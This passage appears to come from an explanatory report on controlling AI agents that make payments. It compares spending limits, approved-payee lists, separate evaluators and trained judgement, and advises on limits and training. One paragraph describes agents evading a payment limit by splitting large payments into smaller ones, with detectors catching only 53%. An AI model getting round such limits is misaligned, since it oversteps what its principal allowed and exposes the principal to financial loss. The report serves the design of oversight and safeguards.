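Spending limits and approved-payee lists, which ordinary code enforces, prevent different errors from those that good judgement prevents:

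| Error | Spending limit | Approved-payee list | Trained judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paying a fraudster's account (case B) | Caps the loss | Prevents it | Prevents it if the agent notices and acts |
| Buying useless data 100,000 times (case A) | Stops it at the limit | No help if the seller is on the list | Can notice that the data is wrong |
| Signing with a supplier that can't deliver (case C) | Caps the loss | Prevents it only by excluding new suppliers | Can find evidence or get safer terms |
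| Paying a genuine seller too much | Helps only above the limit | No help | Can compare quotes |
| Turning away an honest newcomer | No help | Often causes it | Can reduce it |

Agents can get around a payment limit by splitting a large payment into smaller ones. The detectors that Srivastava and Paul tested caught only 53% of these cases. A limit on the daily total would catch more, but it could also block legitimate purchases on a busy day.

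A separate evaluator like the one Zhang and colleagues trained is a compromise between the two. It reviews each action before the agent takes it, and it can handle cases that no written rule covers. Adding it to UI-TARS made the models process about 63% more text, but tasks finished sooner because the agent wasted fewer steps. However, an evaluator that sees only the page the agent sees can be deceived by the same lie. For payments, it should have its own access to the supplier's records.

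A principal should first set outside limits that keep the worst possible loss painful but bearable. Within those limits, it should rely on the agent's judgement. Good test results could justify loosening some limits, for instance by letting the agent in case C sign one-month trials. The owner in case B might keep the approved-payee list however well the agent scores, because suppliers seldom change banks.

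Developers should train agents with and without these limits. If a list always blocks payments to strangers during training, the agent is never penalized for a careless payment and has no reason to learn to check the recipient. The scoring should therefore penalize careless payment attempts even when the list blocks them.
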